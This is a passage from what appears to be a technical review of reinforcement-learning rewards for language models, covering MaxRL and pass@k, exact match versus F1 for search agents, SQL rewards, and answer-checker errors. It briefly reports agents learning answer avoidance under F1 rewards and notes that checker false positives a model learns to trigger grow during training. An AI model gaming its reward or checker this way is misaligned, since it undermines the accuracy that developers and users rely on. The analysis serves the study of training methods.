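
The decline was much smaller when Chen and colleagues trained on written solutions. With cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. The approximate version of DCO they used here reached 64.3% after five epochs, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy. The steep decline in the table is therefore evidence about models that answer without reasoning, and most current models reason first.

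### The logarithm of p contains every pass@k

For reinforcement learning, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called MaxRL, which starts from the series for the logarithm:

log *p* = −[ (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + … ].

Each (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the probability that *k* attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients on both sides removes the constants and gives

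∇log *p* = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

This follows from ∇pass@k = *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇*p*. Dividing by *k* leaves (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇*p*, and summing this geometric series over *k* ≥ 1 gives ∇*p*/*p*. The first term, ∇pass@1, is the gradient of the expected exact-match reward, so ordinary RLVR uses only that term.

This result complicates the explanation from Chen's team, who describe cross-entropy as a loss that maximises pass@1. If there is only one correct string, cross-entropy is −log *p*, and its gradient includes the gradient of pass@k for every k. Minimising it therefore also improves pass@k on the training questions. The decline appeared on test questions, where the model was still confident but often wrong. DCO probably helps by limiting the model's confidence, as other safeguards against overfitting do.

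MaxRL needs only a small change to REINFORCE. Suppose the model samples *N* responses and the checker accepts *K* of them. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π over the accepted responses and divides by *N*, while MaxRL divides by *K*. If *K* is 0, there is no update. On average, the MaxRL update equals the first *N* terms of the series, so drawing more samples changes what the training optimises. (With REINFORCE, more samples only reduce the noise.) A question's weight is then

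(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.01, this weight is 14.9 for 16 samples and 72 for 128. As the number of samples grows, it approaches 100, the weight that log *p* would give. GRPO's weight is about 10 for any number of samples. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantage is (*r* − mean)/mean. If the checker accepts 1 of 16 responses, that response gets an advantage of +15, compared with +3.87 under GRPO.

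The paper tests MaxRL against GRPO and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the other responses in the group as the baseline. In one experiment, small transformers learned to navigate a million generated mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, while their pass@k fell far below its starting level. MaxRL improved more slowly, overtook them at around 30 epochs, and kept pass@k above the starting level for much of the run.

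The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem, and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO model in 7 of the 8 model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to select correct responses, MaxRL used test samples 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficiently as GRPO.

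This is good evidence that the weighting matters for pass@k, at least for models of this size. The benefit for pass@1 is less certain. *ANCORA* (Chengcao Yang, 2026) trained a model on formally verified programs with the same weighting and found no large or consistent difference in final performance between it and GRPO's weighting, though only in early runs without proper controls. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* extends MaxRL to continuous rewards, but it is identical to MaxRL when the reward is 0 or 1, so its experiments add no evidence about exact match.

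### Training for majority vote

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, generalise DCO to other test-time procedures and to reinforcement learning. They treat the procedure as a function that turns *p* into the probability that the selected answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, they multiply each question's gradient by the derivative of that function, which measures how much a small rise in *p* would raise that probability. For pass@N the derivative is *N*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹.

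Majority vote is harder, because the number of votes needed to win depends on how the wrong answers split. Ousherovitch and Tewari approximate it with a fixed threshold of *k* votes out of *N*. The derivative is then *N* C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C counts combinations. With 16 samples and a threshold of 5 votes, the weights are:

| Success probability | Average over samples | Pass@16 | Majority vote of 16 |
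|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

Training for pass@16 concentrates on questions the model rarely solves, while training for majority vote concentrates on those where the correct answer is close to winning the vote. It gives little weight to questions where the correct answer is clearly losing or clearly winning.

The experiments used the Mistral-7B model on MATH. In supervised fine-tuning, training with the pass@64 loss raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. In reinforcement learning, training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

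The results for majority vote are weaker. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained for 16 votes scored 25.9% with 16 votes, and the model trained with the ordinary loss scored 23.6%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. After reinforcement learning, the model trained for 4 votes scored higher with 16 votes (23.0%) than the model trained for 8 (20.9%), although 8 is closer to 16. The model with ordinary training scored 19.2%. Training for a vote seems to help, but these results don't show that the number of votes in training has to match the number at test time.

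### Does RLVR lower pass@k below the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models. Most of the mathematics models were trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, with correctness as the only reward. The RLVR models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

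Yue's team concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses some other solutions. To check whether the base model was merely guessing, they looked at the 25 GSM8K questions it had solved less than 5% of the time but at least once. For 24 of them, it had written at least one solution with correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard RLVR and attributes the limit on what the model can learn to the missing training signal on questions with no accepted response.

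Training can also lower a model's success on questions that it used to solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability between solution strategies that many questions share. Suppose algebra solves most of the training questions and trying cases one by one solves a few others. An update that makes algebra more common raises average accuracy but lowers *p* on the questions that only the second strategy can solve. The paper proves that once strategies have specialised in this way, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one question. The pass@k curves are guaranteed to cross only if this loss reaches the hardest questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses on questions that the base model rarely solves, as this theory would predict. Keeping the trained model close to the base model on those questions preserved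 the rare correct answers.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) questions whether the published crossings are real. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same responses, so one unlucky set of questions can push down a whole stretch of the curve. Yang therefore counts a crossing only if the RLVR model is significantly ahead at some *k* and significantly behind at a larger one, using an error band that holds for all values of *k* at once. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed this test, and only narrowly. None passed after correcting for multiple tests. The other curves may still cross, because 1,000 questions may be too few to detect a small loss.

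The limit on response length also affects whether the crossing appears. Base models tend to write longer responses, and a response that is cut off before its answer scores 0. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses but only 12.2% of the trained model's. No crossing appeared at that limit, but at 32,000 tokens, where few responses were cut off, the crossing was statistically significant.

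Yang then tested four RLVR models at the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, none from DeepScaleR's training set. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, starting at about 10 to 60 samples. Neither 7-billion-parameter model showed a significant loss.

Where crossings did occur, RLVR had made some questions easier and others harder, rather than making hard questions harder in general. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Such a split lowers pass@k even if the average *p* stays the same. If two questions start at *p* = 0.01, and one rises to 0.02 while the other falls to 0.0001, their average pass@256 drops from 0.92 to 0.51. In Yang's data, the whole loss at large *k* came from the 2–3% of base-solved questions on which the trained model had settled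 on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake.

Yang's controlled runs are the clearest evidence that GRPO itself can make a model do worse than its base model when many answers are sampled. Four models were trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, each with a different version of GRPO. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

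Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@k at large *k*. MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the base model's. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models trained with GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm on tasks with many steps, such as crossing a grid or revising code, stayed ahead of their base models as *k* grew. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model by maximum likelihood on the responses sampled during an RLVR run, in their original order. On two mathematics benchmarks, the copy had a higher pass@k at large *k* than the model from the original run, whether that run had used GRPO, RLOO or MaxRL. The sampled responses therefore contained enough information for a higher pass@k, and at least part of the shortfall came from how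 the algorithms had used them.

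## Experiments comparing exact match with imitation and with partial-credit rewards

MaxRL and similar methods keep exact match as the reward but change how much weight each question gets in training. Other experiments replace exact match with cover exact match or token F1. Several of these train search agents, models that can query a search engine while working on a question.

To answer "When did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die?", a search agent might look up who the king was, read the returned passages, look up the death of William IV, and write "20 June 1837" between two answer tags. The extractor takes the text between the tags. Questions like this, which link several facts, are called multi-hop, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle are test sets of them.

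### R1-Searcher: imitation and three rewards

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen-2.5-7B base model in two stages. The first stage used 350 questions and rewarded the model for searching and for correct formatting, regardless of its answer. The second used 8,148 questions, based the reward on the answer, and subtracted 2 for incorrect formatting. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same base model to imitate 4,768 good responses that a related model had written using search.

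The first three columns of the table give EM on each test set, and the last gives cover exact match averaged over all three.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Average cover match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 37.0 | 42.5 | 40.8 | 50.1 |
| EM reward | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| Cover-match reward | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 reward | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 60.6 |

Song and colleagues use the model trained with an F1 reward to compare reinforcement learning with imitation. This model beats imitation by 21 points on HotpotQA and by smaller margins on the other two datasets. The model trained with an exact-match (EM) reward, which is also the evaluation metric, beats imitation only on HotpotQA and does much worse on the other two.

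The training data also differed. The imitation model saw fewer questions, with one response to each, and made three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning sampled 16 responses to every question, so the gap between the two models can't be attributed to the training method alone. After reading outputs, the team concluded that the imitation model searched at worse moments and relied more on its memory. On the Hanover question, it wrongly recalled George III as the last king and searched only for the date of his death.

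The three reward runs are easier to compare because they share a model and data. The run trained with the EM reward scores nearly as well as the other two on HotpotQA but does poorly on 2Wiki and Bamboogle. On 2Wiki, it scored 29.0 on EM, 29.0 on cover match and 30.0 on F1, so almost none of the answers that EM rejected contained the reference or shared many words with it. This rules out the possibility that the low EM score on 2Wiki came from rejecting correct answers with extra words.

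Song and colleagues suggest that EM is too strict a reward for open-ended questions. Their choice of training questions probably made this worse, because the second stage used only questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had needed at least 10 attempts to answer correctly. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is a 44% chance that all 16 of its responses fail. But this doesn't explain why the EM run did well on HotpotQA and badly on 2Wiki, since both datasets supplied training questions.

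The cover-match run scored 1.1 points below the F1 run on cover match, the metric it was trained to raise. This is effectively a tie, because there is only one result per reward. The cover-match run also tended to write long answers padded with irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) cites overlong answers as its reason for replacing an EM reward with F1.

### The opposite result in the Search-R1 setting

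Search-R1 is an earlier search agent whose only reward is EM. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it and compared rewards using PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward. The scores are percentages averaged over seven test sets.

| Reward | 7B model, EM | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, EM | 3B model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
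| EM | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Rewarding the larger model for exact match gave it a higher F1 score than rewarding it for F1. For the smaller model, the two rewards worked almost equally well.

The F1 runs were unstable. At certain points in training, the score and the share of questions the model answered both dropped sharply, while its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. Missing and wrong answers both earn 0, so leaving out an answer that would have been wrong does not lower the reward.

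They therefore subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

reward = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer after a search now earns 0, while a search with no answer earns −0.1. The penalties stopped the collapse and lifted F1 training above EM training on both metrics.

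But this explanation is incomplete, because EM also gives 0 for a missing answer and the EM runs did not collapse. F1 is never lower than EM for the same answer, so the incentive to answer is at least as strong under F1. The collapse must also depend on something else, perhaps how PPO's reward predictor handles partial scores.

The comparison also lacks a run that adds the penalties to the EM reward, so partial credit may account for little of the penalised F1 reward's 0.7-point lead in EM on the 7B model. The lead was also small with REINFORCE in place of PPO. EM training then reached 43.7% on the 7B model and 32.8% on the 3B model, while the team's final system, Search-R1++, which combines REINFORCE with the penalised F1 reward, reached 44.2% and 33.1%. Removing the prompt's requirement for written reasoning before each action had a larger effect on the 7B model, raising EM from 40.3% to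 42.2%.

### A small model and three seeds

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue using GRPO with 5 responses per question. They compared EM, F1, and F1 with a floor as rewards. The floor gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted answer that shares no word with the reference. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which fix the order of the data and the sampling of responses. The table shows average EM over seven test sets at the best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps.

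| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

All nine runs scored far above the untrained model's 9.2%, but the EM reward produced the lowest score with every seed. It also produced the lowest F1 and cover match. If the rewards made no difference, the probability that EM would rank last with all three seeds would be 1/27, or 3.7%. The probability that the same reward, whichever it was, would rank last all three times would be 11%.

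Jayadas and colleagues chose each best checkpoint using the same test questions on which they report scores, which inflates all the scores. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between EM and F1 at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect. That EM run recovered with more training, reaching 31.8% by step 310, compared with 35.2% for F1 and 30.9% for F1 with the floor, so training with the EM reward may just start slowly.

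Their proposed cause is that groups in which every response scores 0 provide no training signal. If five responses to the Hanover question give the answers "June 1837", "1837" and three unrelated dates, all five score 0 under EM. Under F1 they score 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of about +1.63 and +0.72 for the first two and −0.78 for each of the others. Training on F1 therefore favours the responses with the right year, but it would also favour "20 June 1820", which is wrong but has an F1 of 0.67.

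Early in training, about 4.5% of responses were exact matches. If every question had that success rate, 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match, compared with 48% of groups of 16. Larger groups might therefore help as much as partial credit. The team did not record how often all responses in a group received the same reward, so the evidence is indirect. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, as expected if many of their groups had equal rewards.

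The EM-trained models lost points mostly because they failed to finish. On the multi-hop test sets, 22.8% of their responses ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among finished responses that used two searches, the EM-trained models were the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor, though they may have finished easier questions, which would have raised their accuracy. F1 encourages finishing more than EM does because it often gives a wrong answer partial credit, while EM gives it no more than an unfinished response.

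A higher reward in training did not mean more exact matches, because the reward floor gives credit for well-formatted wrong answers. At seed 44, the run with the floor reached the highest average reward, 0.358, compared with 0.216 for the exact-match run. But its best exact-match rate during training was slightly lower, at 20.5% compared with 21.6%.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

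All three studies compare EM with F1, but they differ in almost everything else. The last row averages over three test sets in the first study and seven in the others, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7B | 7B and 3B | 0.8B |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Responses per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
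| EM reward, right / wrong | 1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Cost of a missing answer under plain F1 | format penalty of 2 | none | none |
| Prompt | written reasoning | no reasoning required | short, chosen from 12 variants |
| Training questions | HotpotQA and 2Wiki, filtered for difficulty | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Seeds | one result per reward | one result per reward | three |
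| EM after EM / F1 training | 36.3 / 53.0 | 42.2 / 39.1 (7B) | 27.1 / 30.5 |

The penalty for a missing answer is the best-supported explanation, because the ranking reversed when Xu and colleagues changed it directly. In *R1-Searcher*, a response without answer tags breaks the format rules and loses 2 points, so its F1 run already penalized missing answers. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also combined F1 with a format penalty, giving badly formatted responses a reward of −1, and F1 rose from about 0.38 to 0.55 during training.

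Training with plain F1 doesn't always collapse. The 0.8B runs did not, and Wan and colleagues used F1 with no penalty for a missing answer to train a 7B agent that was competitive with others of its size. Both used GRPO, whereas the runs that collapsed used PPO. The algorithm may therefore matter, but when Xu and colleagues compared three algorithms in the Search-R1 setting, GRPO was the least stable. They made that comparison only with an EM reward, so the algorithms have not been compared with plain F1 in that setting. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor a format reward predicts the collapse, and they do not identify its cause.

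Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, with a right answer still scored 1, doubles the gap between them, but an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation cancels this change. In *R1-Searcher*, however, the format penalty was 2 under both EM and F1. This equalled the gap between a right and a wrong answer under EM, but was twice the largest possible gap under F1. The F1 run therefore had relatively stronger pressure to keep to the format, and no run isolates that effect.

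Question difficulty could also explain why EM training worked better in Xu's study than in Song's. Song's team filtered out the easy questions, which makes exact matches rare, while Xu's team used the whole training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. However, neither team varied difficulty and reward together.

Chance could also explain part of the conflict. With the 0.8B model, changing only the seed moved the EM run's score by up to 5.2 points, more than the 3.1-point gap between EM and F1 in the Search-R1 setting, though larger models may vary less. The 26-point gap on 2Wiki in *R1-Searcher* is far larger, but one failed run could produce it. A direct test would be to train models with EM and F1, each with and without a penalty for missing answers, using several seeds and the same algorithm.

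### The same choice for database queries

Text-to-SQL models turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Exact match can apply to the text of the query or to the result of running it. The conditions "age > 30" and "30 < age" select the same rows, so both count as correct when comparing results, but only the one in the reference does when comparing strings.

Designers also disagree about partial credit here. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) argues that rewarding only exactly correct results usually makes rewards too sparse. It instead gives a small reward for any query that runs, more for a result that overlaps with the correct one, and a much larger bonus for a complete match. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes similar rewards based on the share of matching columns and cells. But according to *Reward Blindness* (2026), the developers of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 rewarded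 only correct results because they thought partial credit made training unstable.

Some rewards still use string comparison to give partial credit. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a reward on the longest stretch of text that the query shares with the reference. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) gives separate rewards for running without error, returning the right result, and naming the right tables and columns, then adds a point if the query is identical to the reference. A correct query that is worded differently therefore receives a lower reward than a copy of the reference, even though both return the same data.

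These are reasons for choosing a reward, not results from direct comparisons. They involve the same trade-off as the search experiments. A strict reward is given only for complete success, so it provides little guidance when success is rare. Partial credit guides training earlier but also rewards some wrong answers.

### Does the matched reward give the best score?

Using a metric as the training reward often doesn't produce the highest score on that metric. In two of the three search studies, models trained on exact match (EM) had lower EM scores than models trained on F1. In the third, models trained on plain F1 had lower F1 scores than models trained on EM. Using the metric as the reward guarantees only that the objective is correct. The model must still find good answers often enough during training to learn from them, and must not learn to give no answer.

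Rewards close to the metric have performed better in other experiments, including the main one by Ranzato and colleagues. Wan and colleagues used a language model to judge test answers. When they replaced their F1 reward with judgments from a cheaper model, which agreed with the test judge in 97.6% of cases, performance rose substantially over three runs. However, a language-model judge also gives credit for correct answers that are worded differently, which F1 misses, so the gain may come as much from a more accurate reward as from a closer match between reward and metric.

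## Errors in extracting and comparing answers

An exact-match reward is only as accurate as its answer checker. The checker can fail when extracting, normalising or comparing answers, usually by rejecting a right answer (a false negative) and less often by accepting a wrong one (a false positive).

### Where the checker goes wrong

Many extractors look for a marked answer, such as one in a box. If a model solves the milk problem but ends with "so she earned 616 dollars" and no box, the extractor finds nothing and the response scores 0. An extractor that takes the last number instead avoids this problem but can pick the wrong number. In the Tulu 3 tests, the choice of extraction method alone changed MATH scores by up to 10 points.

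The comparison can fail even when the extractor works. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied right answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. These are some of the mismatches they describe:

| Reference | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8° | 18.8 | missing unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | interval or inequality |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | equivalent expression |
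| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | named variables |
| any odd number of participants | odd | wording |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | exact or rounded |

A plain string comparison also rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Computer algebra can recognise that these are equal, and can do the same for the cube root in the table, but in other cases whether two answers match depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for an angle, with π/4 as the reference. The answer 45° is right, but a program that treats π/4 as a plain number gets about 0.79, which does not match 45.

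Looser matching rules can accept wrong answers. Some people write 3.14 as "3,14", but a checker that always reads commas as decimal points would also accept "3,14" when it means the two numbers 3 and 14. Sometimes people can disagree about whether an answer is correct. *TinyV* counts 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%, but a stricter reader would reject it.

The reference can also be wrong or incomplete, which better extraction cannot fix. If an equation has two solutions and the dataset stores only one, the checker rejects the full answer and rewards the partial one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected model answers that had been marked wrong. Of these, 16.4% were correct but had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of text-to-SQL questions,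 62% had annotation errors.

### An audit of four checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers on rewritten reference answers instead of model responses. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop, cannot change an answer's meaning, so every rejection of one is a false negative and nobody has to judge it. Other rewrites are deliberately wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

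The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each checker accepted. Xin tested Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face, in two settings.

| Checker | Accepted | Gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade: string, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

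All of the cascade's failures came from expressions that it could not parse. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, but in its default setting 93.0% of its errors involved spaces and punctuation. It would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop, which is easy to fix.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Their acceptance rates differed by only 26 percentage points, so each setting accepted some rewrites that the other rejected. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret when a paper names the library but not the setting.

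Xin counted a failure only if the checker is supposed to handle that form of answer, so the four percentages come from overlapping but different sets of rewrites. Excluding the 2,000 synthetic reference answers narrows the range to 57.5–88.3% and reverses the order of the top two checkers. Real models also do not produce every rewrite equally often. These limits make the audit better evidence of which forms of answer checkers mishandle than of how often they fail in use.

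### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The cascade also accepted wrong answers, and it did so in a predictable pattern. Its numerical step accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if the two differ by at most one part in ten thousand:

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*r*|.

The permitted error for Mrs. Lim's 616 dollars is about 0.06, so the checker rejects 617. For a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted error is exactly 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For a reference answer of one million, it accepts any answer within 100.

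Xin tested four checkers on 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected every answer whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded values, and this one accepts 85.71 for 600/7, but it shouldn't apply to counts, such as the number of ways to do something. Requiring an exact match whenever the answer is a count would fix this.

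### Error rates on real responses

Huang's team measured how checkers perform on answers written by models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected two responses to each question from several models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

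They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. The false-negative rate is one minus recall. The table gives recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column covers a separate set of general questions in fields such as physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
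|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers (precision was at least 0.98 everywhere), but they often reject right ones. VERL's checker, which mainly compares strings, had the lowest recall on every set. Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues say this is because only those models solve the harder questions, and the answers to those questions tend to have more complicated forms.

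High precision does not guarantee a low false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are right. With Math-Verify's precision (0.988) and recall (0.877) on Skywork-OR1, the checker accepts about 702 right answers and 9 of the 200 wrong ones. That is a false-positive rate of about 4%, though GPT-4o may have mislabelled some of the nine.

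The best-known figure on false negatives comes from Xu and colleagues, who had a model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. A manual check of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, although Cai and colleagues and Xin both also quote it as a false-negative rate. If nearly all of the roughly one million responses had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 770,000, and the false-negative rate was 87,000 out of 857,000, or roughly 10%.

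The false-negative rate can be higher in training. On 5,000 hard questions, about 20% of the responses sampled during a GRPO run were false negatives. Early in the run, Prime Verifier marked every response in the group wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for 35%. In the 15% that make up the difference, Prime Verifier rejected right answers that could have provided a training signal.

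### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let *q* be the probability that a sampled response is really right. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate. The checker accepts a right response with probability 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one with probability ρ₀, so the expected reward is

*p* = (1 − ρ₁)*q* + ρ₀(1 − *q*) = ρ₀ + *Jq*, where *J* = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

If the two rates are the same for all responses, then ∇*p* = *J*∇*q*. If *J* is positive, training on the faulty reward moves the model in the same average direction as training on an accurate one, but the average step is scaled by *J*. If *J* is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness. If *J* is negative, training makes right answers less likely.

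If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, then *J* = 0.7. When 4 of 16 responses to the milk problem are right, the checker accepts on average 3.2 of the 4 right responses and 1.2 of the 12 wrong ones. The mean reward is 4.4/16 = 0.275, and the standard deviation is about 0.45. Under GRPO, a right response has an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.275)/0.45, or about +1.18, and a wrong one about −0.39. With a perfect checker, these would be +1.73 and −0.58. The imperfect checker's signal is about two-thirds as strong with similar noise, so training needs roughly twice as many responses to estimate the direction equally well.

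Several experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi fit this account. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so *J* was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test set, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they flipped 50%, *J* was 0 and the model learned nothing. In experiments on code generation, Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at *J* = 0.

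Other results show that *J* is not enough to predict what happens:

- At *J* = 0.3, Rad's models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Without noise the score was 20.8.
- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv's team flipped 30% of the rewards, although *J* was still 0.4.
- El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. They trained for a fixed number of epochs, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without GRPO's usual limit on each step. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

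When the training budget is fixed, slower learning leads to a lower final score. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model, a weaker reward signal also leads to a lower final score, even with unlimited time, because it offsets less of the penalty.

The derivation also assumes that errors are unrelated to what the response contains. Cai's team broke this assumption by making the false-negative rate 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. *J* was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, so the model should have improved, but its average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. Wrong references are not random either. When Zhu and Kang replaced references with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell further as they replaced more. The most dangerous errors are false positives that a model can learn to trigger, because training then makes them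 more frequent.

### When training and evaluation use different checkers

When a model is trained with a strict checker and evaluated with a lenient one, its formatting doesn't lower its score, because it has learned to write answers in forms that both checkers accept. But it may be less skilled at questions where the strict checker rejects nearly every right answer, because those questions never provided a useful training signal.

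If training is lenient and evaluation strict, the model gets no extra reward in training for writing an answer the way the reference does. For example, a strictly trained model might answer 70% of questions correctly and always use an accepted form, while a leniently trained one answers 75% correctly but writes a tenth of those answers in a form that the strict checker rejects. The leniently trained model then scores higher under the lenient checker, at 75% against 70%, but lower under the strict one, at 67.5% against 70%.

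In the *TinyV* experiments, Xu's team trained one model with Prime Verifier alone and another with TinyV, a small language model that re-examines each rejected answer. They used Prime Verifier to score three sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. A language model graded a fourth set, HardVerify-Math, which contains 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Base model | Reward in training | HardVerify-Math (lenient) | Mean of the other three (strict) |
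|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 55.3% |
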